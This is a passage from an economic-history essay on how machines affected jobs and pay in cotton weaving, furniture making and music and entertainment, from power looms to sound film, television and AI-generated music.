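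Allen supports this with the case of linen in Ulster. Manufacturers there could have used cotton power looms with small changes to the machines, but they kept hand weavers through the 1840s because Irish wages were low. They adopted power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose.

Allen explains why the first power looms were profitable at the high weaving wages of 1800 to 1814. This is consistent with the argument in *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, that low weaving wages delayed the power loom. Once pay fell, hand-woven cloth became so cheap that mills had less reason to switch, which may be why the loom spread slowly until it became much faster. Looms reached about 100 picks a minute by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860.

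Allen's figures also show that most of the cost of cloth was still marginal. In a year of 50 weeks at 72 hours each, a 100-loom mill running at Horrocks's speed would have made about 8,600 pieces. The yarn for them would have cost about £6,800, one and a half times the cost of the whole mill. Spread over ten years without interest, the mill's cost would have added only about 13 pence to a piece that sold for 279 pence.

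Yarn accounted for 189 of those 279 pence, so weaving labor was at most about a third of the price. At that share, assuming fixed proportions, a machine that saves weaving labor adds weaving jobs only if the elasticity of demand for cloth exceeds about 3, and Bessen's estimate for 1810 is 2.13. Cheaper yarn adds weaving jobs at any elasticity above zero. Cost structure, unlike demand elasticity alone, can therefore explain why two machines in the same industry, whose cloth went to much the same buyers, had opposite effects on weavers.

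This comparison is rough because Bessen's estimate is for American buyers and covers all mill work, including spinning, while British cloth was sold worldwide. But it fits what happened to employment. Acemoglu and Johnson find that power-loom weaving never employed nearly as many people as hand weaving had at its peak. The table draws on the series they reproduce from the statistician George Wood.

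| Year | Hand weavers | Weavers in factories | All factory workers, including spinners | All cotton workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | No figure | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Few | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 | 319,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | No figure | 277,000 | 330,000 |
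| 1862 | 3,000 | No figure | 452,000 | 455,000 |

The industry employed more people in 1862 than in 1820, but the total fell by nearly a quarter between 1831 and 1847, and hand weaving had almost disappeared by 1862. Few of the new jobs went to the men who had lost theirs, since the first workers on the steam looms were nearly all women, according to *Lancashire Cotton Industry*. The earlier figures are approximate. Wood gives the same number of hand weavers, 240,000, for every listed year from 1820 to 1831, which looks more like a repeated estimate than a count.

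### Many small firms

Competition determined who got the savings. A mill was expensive for a weaver but not for a merchant, and the smallest efficient mill was small compared with the market. According to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook, there were 14 power-loom factories around Manchester in 1818, with about 2,000 looms, and 32 in 1821, with 5,732. The average mill grew from about 140 looms to 180, not far above Allen's minimum. In Sutton's terms, the cost of a mill was an exogenous sunk cost, and the number of mills grew with the market.

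Starting a business that gave out work to hand weavers was easier still. One witness told Parliament that a man needed only a winding machine, a warping mill and credit for some yarn. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* describes these small masters offering their goods at the Manchester Exchange three times a week and accepting almost any price. Such firms survived into the 1850s in the mill town of Preston, according to Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60*.

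With so many sellers, lower costs quickly led to lower prices, as Bessen's model assumes. This helped weavers when yarn became cheaper, because cheaper cloth brought more orders. But competition did not protect them from pay cuts by masters, and the savings from those cuts went largely to people who bought cloth.

### What cut the weavers' pay

Acemoglu and Johnson put a hand weaver's average pay at 240 pence (one pound) a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820. Prices changed much less, so weavers' real pay more than halved. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence a week.

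Power looms were still rare for most of this time. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Running factory hours at 65 picks a minute, the best speed Allen gives for those years, the looms of 1813 could do the work of about 4,000 of the 212,000 hand weavers, and those of 1820 the work of up to 25,000 of 240,000. Other historians rate the loom much higher. Acemoglu and Johnson cite David Landes's figure that by the mid-1820s it was as much as seven and a half times as productive as a hand loom. Even at that ratio, the looms of 1813 would have matched only 18,000 hand weavers.

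The power loom is a poor explanation for the early part of the fall in weavers' pay. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* reports that the price paid for weaving one standard length of cambric, a fine cotton, fell from about 31 shillings in 1800 to 22 in 1810 and 12 in 1820. It judges that competition from power looms was not serious before 1812 at the earliest. Allen dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s, when power looms were spreading quickly, but the same paper also says that weavers' fortunes reversed after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815.

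The entry of new weavers fits the early fall in pay better than the power loom does. High pay drew farm laborers and others into hand weaving, as *The Industrial Revolution* describes, and the number of hand weavers rose by about 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their pay was falling. If the power loom had been the main cause, their numbers should have fallen or stopped growing. Weavers also worked longer as the rate for each piece fell. Some had worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s many worked six days of 14 to 16 hours, which put more cloth on the market and pushed rates down further.

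The end of the wars probably explains some of the sharpest drops. A weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 34 in 1815 and 27 in 1816. Power looms could not have spread fast enough to halve a family's income in two years. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* objects that wartime disruption, bad harvests and heavy taxes hurt everyone, while weavers suffered far more and their situation got worse after the peace. That is a good argument against the war as the only cause, but a slump could still have hit weavers especially hard because there were already too many of them. Official investigators found the largest cuts in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. The 1826 cut followed a financial crisis so severe that the Bank of France had to rescue the Bank of England, according to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*.

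The Select Committee on Emigration's 1827 report, *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, blamed both an excess of workers and the move to power looms. The dates suggest that the excess of workers cut pay first, slumps cut it further, and the power loom later prevented any recovery and eliminated the jobs. Britain had about 55,500 power looms in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833, and the number of hand weavers fell steadily after 1831. If that is right, the weavers are a weaker precedent than many accounts suggest for a machine causing a sudden collapse in pay, but a strong one for how completely a machine can eventually eliminate an occupation.

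For a long time, most weavers stayed in the trade. Landes thought they preferred poverty to factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the explanation but point out that few other jobs were available, since factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and no other industry in Lancashire was booming.

### Ricardo, bargaining power and new tasks

The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during these years. In 1817 he rejected fellow economist John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labor. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour." Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, saying that his opinion had changed considerably and that machinery could hurt workers. In a letter that year he wrote that if machines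 could do all the work that people did, nobody would need labor at all. In the theory, this is the case where labor's share of marginal cost reaches zero.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably influenced Ricardo. He joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height, and that August troops violently broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester. But they acknowledge that nobody has found a particular moment that changed his mind, and he had known Barton's argument for years. If the weavers did persuade him, he may have drawn a sound conclusion from a case in which machines had done only part of the damage by 1820.

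Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that the loom's effect on workers was not inevitable. They say workers gain from automation when growth creates enough work elsewhere or when new technology brings new tasks that only people can do. The spinning machines had created work in weaving, but there was no comparable hand trade for cheaper weaving to expand, since machines already did the spinning. New tasks, such as those on the railways, began to appear only in the 1830s and were not widespread until after 1850. Real pay in the cotton factories barely rose between 1820 and 1850, so even workers who kept their jobs in Britain's most innovative industry gained little.

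They also argue that workers had little power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from organizing to raise wages. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the authorities jailed strikers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Employers faced no such restrictions, and by some contemporary accounts mill owners agreed not to hire workers who had left another local mill.

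Weavers couldn't resist pay cuts because they had little bargaining power, but it is less clear that stronger unions would have saved them. Newcomers could learn coarse weaving quickly and undercut any agreed rate, and small masters who sold at almost any price had little profit to share. Mill owners had more profit. Acemoglu and Johnson say that successful ones made huge profits, while Allen cites an estimate that capital in the cotton industry earned about 13% a year, within the 10 to 15% that investors expected. Pay improved in the same decades that brought new tasks, wider voting rights and stronger unions, so the British record cannot show how much each contributed.

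## Production surveys and employment series for furniture

Machines cut the labor in each chair and table, but every piece still needed wood, machine time, some handwork and transport to the buyer. Furniture can therefore show what happens when machines remove much of the labor in a unit but leave the other marginal costs in place. The evidence on labor savings is unusually direct because in the 1890s the US government recorded how long the same goods took to make by hand and by machine.

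### The survey of 1899

In 1894 Congress asked Carroll D. Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, to investigate how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. Wright's staff published *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899. Its nearly 1,600 pages cover 672 narrowly defined products, 626 of them manufactured, including a cane-seat maple chair in a Grecian pattern.

For each product, the staff compared a workshop that used old hand methods with a factory that used the most modern machines. They listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers' occupations, the time each worker spent and the wages paid. They then matched the hand operations to the factory ones and scaled the times to a standard quantity. For example, one plant took an hour to cut the iron for 300 garden rakes, so the report lists 2 minutes and 24 seconds for a dozen.

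The tables were too complicated for Wright to average. More than a century later, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode digitized them. In *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), they calculate that making a product in a factory took on average 14% of the time it took by hand.

| | Hand workshops | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Labor time for the same quantity | 100 | 14 |
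| Operations using steam or water power | 3% | 48% |
| Operations per worker (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Operations needed for one type of men's shoe | 72 | 173 |

About half of the factory operations used no steam or water power, yet workers did them faster than hand workers had. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) attribute only a quarter to a third of the time saved on matched operations to powered machinery. Dividing the work more finely and producing in larger quantities were about as important.

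Furniture making went through the same division of labor. In *Letter LXIII*, the journalist Henry Mayhew quotes a cabinet-maker in Victorian London who said that a general hand had to be able to make anything from a comb tray to a bookcase, or lose his place. In Gustav Stickley's American furniture factory, by contrast, even a simple bench passed through many workers with specialized skills, according to the Stickley Museum's *Making Furniture in a Factory Setting*.

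Factories also saved time by turning marginal costs into fixed ones. A shoemaker working by hand carved a wooden form for each customer's feet, which took about 54 minutes a pair. Shoe factories bought standard forms and used each for thousands of pairs. Templates similarly let workers in a furniture factory cut hundreds of identical legs without measuring each one.

The finer division of labor also changed who did the work. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) find in *De-skilling* that less skilled workers took over in about 36% of the matched operations. Powered machinery accounts for only about 16% of that shift, and the division of labor for much more. Skilled craftsmen could therefore lose work even in operations that had not been mechanized.

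Factories also created new work. A third of their operations, such as running the steam engine, supervising workers and inspecting finished goods, had no counterpart in the hand workshop, but these operations took only 16% of the factory's labor time. Only 4% of hand operations disappeared without a replacement. The sevenfold saving already accounts for the new work because it compares the total time for each product.

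The saving for a typical chair could have been larger or smaller than sevenfold. Wright's staff chose the products and factories deliberately rather than at random, and they looked for the most advanced factories. They found hand production from the 1890s for only a quarter of the products. For the rest they used older records, one of them from 1813, and on average the hand data are about three decades older than the factory data. Some of the measured saving may therefore come from general progress over those decades. Lower factory quality is unlikely to explain the saving, since the staff judged the factory version better far more often than the handmade one.

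Claims about single machines can be much more misleading. An Indianapolis company advertised a carving machine as doing the work of 25 hand carvers. Even if that was true, and the machine removed 96% of the carving labor, it would have saved only about 19% of the total labor in a piece if carving was a fifth of it.

### What labor time leaves out

The survey recorded the wage cost of each operation, but not the price of the product or the cost of wood, power and machines, so it cannot show labor's share of marginal cost.

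Suppose a handmade chair cost $10, again with $6 for labor and $4 for wood and everything else. If each chair then takes one-seventh as much labor at the same wage, it costs $4.86. To keep the same number of workers, the factory has to sell seven times as many chairs, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.7.

Prices in Stickley's range suggest that these other costs mattered. According to the Stickley Museum, a bench wrapped in Spanish leather cost more than a similar seat with a wooden top, which sold for $13, and took more wood, leather and time to make.

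An employment series can hide the effect of machines on labor. If a factory keeps 100 workers while the labor in each chair halves, it makes twice as many chairs, but its employment stays the same. Detecting the change requires a measure of labor per chair, which a production survey provides. But the survey doesn't measure how many chairs people went on to buy, so it can't be used to predict employment.

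Pay statistics don't fill this gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wages and Hours of Labor in the Lumber, Millwork, and Furniture Industries* (1913) covers furniture making from 1890 to 1912, but it records the hours people worked, not the time it took to make a table.

### Machines, imports and the housing slump

Labor per unit kept falling after Wright's survey. In American manufacturing as a whole, workers per unit of output roughly halved between 1899 and 1937, though the change varied widely between industries. Yet furniture makers were still adding workers at the end of the century. Federal payroll statistics show roughly 680,000 people employed in furniture and related products, including kitchen cabinets and mattresses, in 2000. Population, incomes and the number of homes had all grown greatly by then, so cheaper furniture probably explains only part of the growth in employment.

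The industry then lost almost half of its jobs in ten years. Employment was roughly 360,000 in 2010, and it has stayed below 400,000 since.

Mechanization is a poor explanation for such a sudden fall, because furniture factories had been mechanizing for more than a century without one. The fall coincided with rapid growth in imports from China, especially of wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, and with the collapse of American house building after 2006.

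The timing of the job losses helps to separate the effect of imports from that of the housing slump. Roughly 120,000 jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2006, when Americans were buying and furnishing homes at a record pace. Weak demand cannot explain that loss, so imports were probably the main cause. Another 200,000 or so disappeared between 2006 and 2010. The housing slump must explain much of that, since people who don't move buy fewer cabinets and beds, but imports were still taking sales from American factories.

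Research on trade with China suggests that imports played a large role in furniture's job losses. Economists compared American industries and regions that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less, using the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to exclude changes in American demand. The more exposed industries and regions lost more factory jobs, and furniture was among the most exposed industries. Furniture workers have long earned less than the average factory worker, and factories in poorer countries could do the work that each piece still required for much less.

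These studies estimate the effect of imports, but not how many jobs machines would have removed anyway. Output per worker is not a reliable guide to those job losses either. A company that closes its carving room and buys carved parts from Asia can sell the same furniture with fewer American workers, so its output per worker rises without any new machine.

In 2005 the United States imposed duties on Chinese wooden bedroom furniture that it judged to be unfairly cheap. Much of the production moved to Vietnam instead of returning to American factories, which suggests that makers were still looking for low wages. Wages would have mattered much less to their choice of location if machines had already replaced most of the labor.

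Furniture therefore complicates the hypothesis that employment can rise with output when each unit takes some labor. Furniture prices in the United States fell over the 2000s, while overall consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Americans bought more furniture, and making it required workers, but many of those workers were in China and Vietnam.

### Leaving assembly to the buyer

Flat-pack furniture moved some labor from the factory to the customer, who assembles the parts at home. IKEA began selling it in 1956, after one of its designers took the legs off a table to fit it into a car.

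Suppose a factory pays $15 in wages to assemble a wardrobe, and delivery costs $45 assembled but only $15 as a flat box. Selling the wardrobe flat-packed saves $45 in total. If the buyer needs two hours to assemble it, flat-pack is a good deal for anyone who values that time at less than $22.50 an hour.

The buyer spends two hours on work that a practiced factory worker could do in a fraction of the time, so the total labor in the wardrobe may well rise. Nobody pays for the buyer's hours, so they appear in neither payrolls nor the price. An economist looking only at the factory would find less labor in each wardrobe and might attribute the drop to a machine. Wright's method would also miss the transfer of work to the buyer, because it covered work only until the goods were ready to ship.

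Flat-pack also moves some skilled work into the fixed cost, because someone has to design joints that an amateur can close with a simple tool and then draw the instructions. Some customers still pay for assembly, for example by hiring a helper through TaskRabbit, an odd-job service that IKEA bought in 2017. The assembly is then paid work again, but in a service industry instead of a factory.

### The handmade trade

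Handmade furniture still sells at craft fairs, but the vast majority of furniture is mass-produced, as EIG points out. EIG doesn't estimate the size of the handmade trade, and no reliable figure appears to exist. Official statistics classify furniture makers by product rather than production method, and payroll counts leave out self-employed craftspeople.

The meaning of "handmade" is also unclear. The most modern factories of the 1890s did about half of their operations without steam or water power, while many of today's craft workshops use electric saws and sanders. Estimates could therefore differ several-fold depending on the definition. The prediction that hand-written software will survive, as handmade furniture has, relies on a niche that nobody has measured.

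### Why so many firms remain

Thousands of firms still make furniture in the United States, and no single company dominates the household market. Office furniture is more concentrated, because a few large companies supply whole buildings at a time.

Fixed costs in furniture are moderate, and finished pieces are bulky. Suppose a wardrobe factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year. That adds $100 to the cost of each wardrobe if the factory makes 10,000 a year and $25 if it makes 40,000. Doubling output to 80,000 saves only another $12.50 on each. If delivery to the additional, more distant customers costs $30 more, a rival near them that makes 40,000 wardrobes can sell to them for less. The market then has room for many factories, each serving the customers it can deliver to cheaply.

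In Sutton's terms, a factory and its saws are mostly exogenous sunk costs. Furniture companies also spend on design and advertising, but shoppers often buy a sofa without knowing who made it, so outspending rivals on a brand helps less than it does for many other products. A growing market therefore attracts more firms, and competition makes them pass most savings on to buyers, as it did in cotton.

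Transport costs also protected American factories from foreign ones until container shipping and flat-pack designs made furniture much cheaper to ship. Imports then hurt the large factories that made standard bedroom sets far more than the small shops that built cabinets to fit a particular kitchen. Those shops' customers wanted pieces made to their own measurements, often within weeks, which factories in Asia could rarely offer.

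## Records and a natural experiment in music and entertainment

Sound film eliminated the need for musicians at each showing, whereas cotton mills and furniture factories only reduced the labor needed for each unit of output. Someone still had to tend a loom for every yard of cloth, but a theater could show a film with recorded music any number of times without paying musicians.

### The theater orchestras

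About 22,000 musicians, a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), played in American movie theaters in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). Sound equipment cost a theater between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year. The equipment paid for itself in roughly two to four months, not counting film rental and running costs.

Smaller theaters had less to gain from sound equipment. The orchestra's cost works out to about $64 a week per musician. *Labor Troubles*, a history of Hollywood's labor disputes, gives a similar figure of $60 as the usual pay in Des Moines and Omaha, where players went on strike in 1928. At $60 a week, the equipment would pay for itself in 7 to 12 months if it replaced a five-piece band, and in three to five years if it replaced one pianist. This may help explain why theaters took several years to convert.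 *When the Talkies Came to Hollywood* (1956) reports that fewer than 9,000 theaters had sound equipment at the end of 1929 and 13,000 had it two years later.

Weekly movie attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, but no increase could have saved the orchestras' jobs, because extra showings of sound films needed no musicians. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics study (1931) recounted in *The Birth of the Talkies*, 9,885 of the roughly 20,000 theater musicians working in 1928 lost their jobs within two years.

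This was hard to foresee from early counts. In August 1928 the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, said the union had lost only about 350 jobs nationally. By the end of that year, as many as 2,600 theater musicians were looking for work. In 1929 the AFM counted 3,000 unemployed, while a rival group claimed 35,000, more than the total number of theater musicians in the country.

The Depression is a poor explanation for the first wave of job losses, since theaters were dismissing orchestras while attendance was rising, but it made other work much harder to find. In Britain, the effects of the Depression and talking films were harder to separate. The Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were unemployed and that nobody could say how many had lost their work to talking films (Hansard, 1931).

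Few of the lost jobs reappeared in the studios. By Weber's estimate, the whole film music industry employed about 250 Hollywood players in 1930, one for every 88 theater musicians of 1926. In the entry model with an elasticity of substitution of 4, a quarter of the work would have survived. That model assumes all the money left for first copies goes to the same trade. But the budget for a film's first copy also has to cover actors, sets and cameras, and theaters and studios had no reason to put their savings from cutting orchestras into more music.

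### Why the strikes failed

Musicians fought the change in many cities. In 1927 a St. Louis union won seven weeks of full pay for musicians who did not play. Some theaters there later kept a few musicians to play for about 90 seconds between films. In Seattle a theater manager offered to hire eight players but closed the theater rather than hire the fifteen the union demanded, and someone dynamited three of his theaters.

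None of this stopped the layoffs. A strike pressures an employer by withholding work the employer needs, and a theater with sound equipment didn't need the orchestra. The strikers' other option was to persuade people such as stagehands and customers to stay away.

Projectionists were in a much stronger position, because every showing needed one. Sound on separate discs also gave them more to do, since they had to keep the disc in step with the film and adjust the volume. One Minneapolis theater agreed to pay them $150 a week and put a second operator on each shift. Their advantage shrank when studios moved the sound onto the film and standardized its volume. The job became routine, and New York projectionists accepted a 25% pay cut over two years.

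The AFM also appealed to the public. It taxed members 2% of their pay for a fund that reached $1.5 million by the end of 1928, and it bought advertisements against "canned music". One showed an iron man ripping the strings from a harp. Audiences kept going to sound films. The New York branch tried picketing theaters in 1936 and ended its campaign in July 1937.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

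In 1929, New York members of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) proposed a surcharge on recorded music and royalties on sound films to pay for the relief of unemployed musicians. In 1937 their delegates also proposed a ban on recording, which the national union firmly opposed. In 1942, under a new president, James Petrillo, the AFM adopted both ideas.

From August 1942, members of the American Federation of Musicians refused to make records. The record companies had stockpiled recordings, and they could still record singers without instruments because singers did not belong to the union. Decca settled in 1943, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. President Roosevelt failed to end the ban, according to a chapter title in Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953).

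The ban had more effect than the theater strikes because the union withheld labor that the companies still needed. Old recordings could fill the gap for a while, but the companies needed musicians to make the first copy of any new hit.

Under the settlement, the companies paid a royalty on each record sold, from a fraction of a cent on cheap records to a few cents on expensive ones. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. At one cent a record, the royalties on a million copies would have paid a 15-piece band for 33 concerts, at $20 per player per concert.

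The royalty tied part of musicians' income to the number of copies sold, even though their labor was a fixed cost, and so restored some of the link between sales and work that recording had broken. But it funded concerts, not theater orchestras, and it depended on the union controlling nearly all the skilled players a record company might hire. In 1947 Congress restricted unions' control of such funds, and after the union's second recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over the payments.

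### Film actors

Sound changed the skills film actors needed but left their labor where it had always been, in the cost of making the first copy. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, followed nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. More careers ended during the transition to sound, among both major stars and minor actors.

Hanssen measures this with a hazard rate, the chance that a working actor's film career ends in a given year. It was 30 to 50% lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10% lower in the sound era. If the rate during the transition was 20%, for example, it would have been 10 to 14% before and 18% afterwards. The average career would then have lasted seven to ten years in silent films and under six in sound films.

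Yet the total number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound increased demand for films. An actor who lost work in 1929 could therefore have missed out on this growth. Some of the newcomers came from the stage. The actors' union, Equity, counted 2,800 people whom studios had brought in for sound films.

Extras did worse. Early sound films had smaller casts and fewer crowd scenes, and extras' total earnings fell by $333,000 from 1927 to 1928. By 1930 Hollywood's central casting office had more than 17,500 people registered but work for about 800 a day.

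| Trade | Where sound film needed its labor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theater musicians | Nowhere | About half displaced between 1928 and 1930 |
| Studio musicians | In the first copy | About 250 jobs in Hollywood by 1930 |
| Projectionists | In every showing | Better pay at first, then cuts as the work got easier |
| Film actors | In the first copy | More actors cast, but shorter careers |
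| Film extras | In the first copy, but fewer of them | Less work from 1928 |

The theater musicians and projectionists in the table fit the cost-structure hypothesis. The table also shows that knowing a worker helps make the first copy is of little use in forecasting by itself. Actors and studio musicians both worked on the first copy, but a film still needed a cast, while it needed far fewer musicians than had worked in all the theaters that showed it.

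### Television as a natural experiment

We cannot tell from the history of sound film exactly how many jobs the technology removed, because it reached the whole country within a few years of the Depression. The way television spread makes its effects easier to measure, and Koenig used that spread to test Rosen's theory of superstars.

The earliest television stations made most of their own shows because recordings looked poor, few cables connected stations, and federal rules required each station to have its main studio in the community it served. A new station therefore gave performers in its city a much larger audience, while performers in other cities had to wait for their own stations.

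Comparing cities with and without stations could still mislead if stations opened where entertainment was already booming. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, ranked places by characteristics such as population, not by the state of local show business. In 1948 it discovered that its model of signal range was wrong and that neighboring stations were interfering with each other. It stopped issuing licenses for four years, which left some cities without the stations they had been about to get.

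The blocking of television stations in some cities created a natural experiment, in which an event affects some places but not similar ones without a researcher choosing which. The cities with blocked stations work as a placebo test, because if top performers' pay had risen there too, something other than television would have been responsible.

Koenig used the censuses of 1940 to 1970 to compare actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers across 722 local labor markets. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in places that didn't get a television station from the change over the same years in places that did. If the share of very highly paid entertainers rose from 4% to 9% in places that got a station and from 4% to 5% in the others, the estimated effect would be four percentage points.

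Top pay in the blocked cities showed no such increase. Doctors, engineers and managers in cities with stations also saw no rise in top pay, so a general local boom was not the cause. After videotape arrived in 1956, production moved to Los Angeles and New York, and by 1969 the pay advantage in the early television cities had disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, failed to become a national star and reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

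### What happened to entertainers

| Outcome | Estimated effect of television | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Audience for the largest local shows | Nearly three times as large | February 2021 draft |
| Revenue of stars' shows | About doubled | February 2021 draft |
| Share of entertainers earning enough to be in the top 1% of all US earners | Up by about four points, from a base of about 4% | Published article |
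| Top 1% of entertainers' share of all entertainers' income | Up 57%, or 38% in a narrower comparison | Appendix to the published article |
| Number of entertainers employed | Down about 13% | Published article |

The audience figure is the least certain. Koenig put the increase at nearly fourfold in June 2020 and nearly threefold in the February 2021 draft, while the December 2021 version describes television audiences only as an order of magnitude larger than live ones. According to the 2021 draft, live shows reached 1,165 people on average, and the median television station could reach about 75,000 households. That second figure counts all households with a set within range, whether or not they watched a particular show.

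The income-share figure of "about 50%" falls between the two estimates in Koenig's appendix, which are 57% for all the larger labor markets and 38% for places that either had television stations or had theirs blocked. Both estimates assume a particular shape for the distribution of the highest incomes, because the census did not record exact wages above a ceiling. The doubling of the number of very high earners does not depend on that assumption, so it is the stronger evidence that television raised top pay.

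The gains shrank quickly below the top. The number of entertainers earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American wages rose by about half, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The share earning between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share in the lowest quarter rose.

Koenig estimated the effect on employment with a different comparison, between places that could receive television and places that could not. Signals often reached places with no station of their own, where local entertainers lost audiences without gaining a chance to appear on television. Employment fell by about 13%, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1% to about 22%.

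The placebo test is also weaker for employment than for top pay. Employment was 5% higher in places where blocked stations would have provided a signal than elsewhere, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. This estimate is consistent with no effect, but also with a loss of about 10%. A check on employment between 1930 and 1940 found no sign that places about to receive television were already losing entertainers.

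Spending at county fairs independently supports the idea that television drew customers away. Koenig collected records for more than 4,000 fairs from 1946 to 1957. Spending on grandstand shows, which resembled television, fell substantially, while spending on rides and candy held up.

Every early broadcast needed live performers, just as every theater show did. Television cut jobs because one performance could serve far more people, which reduced the labor needed per viewer. A forecaster who counted labor per show would have missed this reduction.

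### Competition for the stars

Larger audiences raised top pay only where stations competed for performers. The share of entertainers in the top 1% of American earners rose by less than one percentage point in places with one station, compared with nearly ten points in places with several. The increase was similarly small where the FCC had blocked a second station.

This evidence comes from few places, since stations filmed in only about 5% of local labor markets in 1949. The cities with several stations were generally the largest, so city size may account for part of the difference. The estimate for competing stations also has a margin of error nearly as large as the estimate. The blocked second stations help separate competition from other features of promising television markets, but there were few of them.

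Even with competition, stars got only part of the gain. In the 2021 draft, Koenig estimates that each extra dollar of show revenue raised the star's pay by 22 cents. The rest went to others, such as station owners, or covered other costs.

The draft also attributes about two-thirds of the growth in top entertainers' pay between 1939 and 2010 to larger audiences, but it miscalculates the effect. It multiplies a 200-fold growth in audiences by an elasticity of 0.17 to get a 34-fold rise in pay. With that elasticity, pay grows in proportion to audience size raised to the power 0.17, so it would rise only about 2.5-fold. On these estimates, larger audiences explain far less than two-thirds of the growth in pay.

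Television mostly hired people who were already successful. Koenig traced 59 of the top television performers of 1949 to their 1940 census records and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners, allowing for age, education and gender. Television therefore probably didn't simply require different talents. The finding doesn't show whether stars are paid for being good, as Rosen argues, or for being famous, as Adler argues, because high earnings before television could reflect either.

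### Musicians since 1900

EIG cites the more than 200,000 musicians and composers now working in the United States as evidence that demand for live performers survives automation. A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. By those figures, the number of musicians per person has fallen by about 45%.

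The reader's calculation is better for judging what happened to the occupation, but changes in census categories may exaggerate the fall. According to Koenig's appendix, the census grouped music teachers with musicians before 1970. If an early count includes teachers and a recent one leaves them out, part of the decline comes only from the change in categories. A census also records people's main occupation, so it doesn't count a schoolteacher who plays weddings on Saturdays as a musician.

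Americans are several times richer than in 1900 and hear far more music. If each hour of listening still took the labor of a live performance, the number of musicians would have grown much faster than the population. Instead, the number of musicians per person roughly halved, so recording probably reduced demand for musicians by more than that fall suggests. Recording did not eliminate the occupation, because many customers still want live music.

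### Streaming, concerts and AI music

Streaming brings the cost of one more play of a recording close to zero, since no disc has to be made. Streaming supplied more than two-thirds of the recorded music industry's revenue of almost $30 billion in 2024. Spotify, the largest service, reported that about 1,500 artists each generated over $1 million in royalties there that year, while the artist ranked 100,000th generated about $6,000. Those sums are before labels, songwriters and other rights holders take their shares. About 86% of the 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023 had 1,000 plays or fewer that year.

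Concerts still need performers every night, and live work is the most common source of income for American musicians. But concert income is very unequal. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. Large screens and sound systems let one show fill a stadium but don't help the average bar band, so the superstar effect works within live music too.

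Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, receive roughly two-thirds of the world's recorded music revenue, although anyone can now release a song for a few dollars. Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict this concentration. Cheap recording lets many musicians enter the market, but competing for attention is expensive, which favors companies that can spend heavily on promotion. Their old catalogs add to the three companies' advantage. Koenig's results suggest that such concentration could hold down artists' pay, but artists can now sign with independent labels or distribute their own music, which a performer in a one-station city could not do.

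AI systems can now generate a complete song from a short description, which removes most of the human labor from making the first copy. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, a third of all new deliveries. They accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged most of those plays to be fraudulent.

Most streaming services pay artists from a common pool in proportion to plays. In a $10 billion pool, AI tracks would take $50 million with 0.5% of plays and $1 billion with 10%. Musicians lose income only as listeners switch to AI tracks, so the number of new songs is a poor measure of the threat to them. Background music for advertisements and videos is more exposed, because buyers often need something suitable and may not care who made it. Another recording ban would put less pressure on AI music companies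 than the 1942 ban put on record companies, because they have already trained their systems on decades of recordings.

### How far the television result reaches

Koenig's study shows, more convincingly than a history of one industry could, that a technology can raise top pay and remove ordinary jobs in the same trade. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Television left most live entertainment in place, so the study's 13% estimate is not a natural starting point for a technology that can replace a whole service. The estimate is also not a national total, because the method compares places and cannot detect a change that affected all of them equally.

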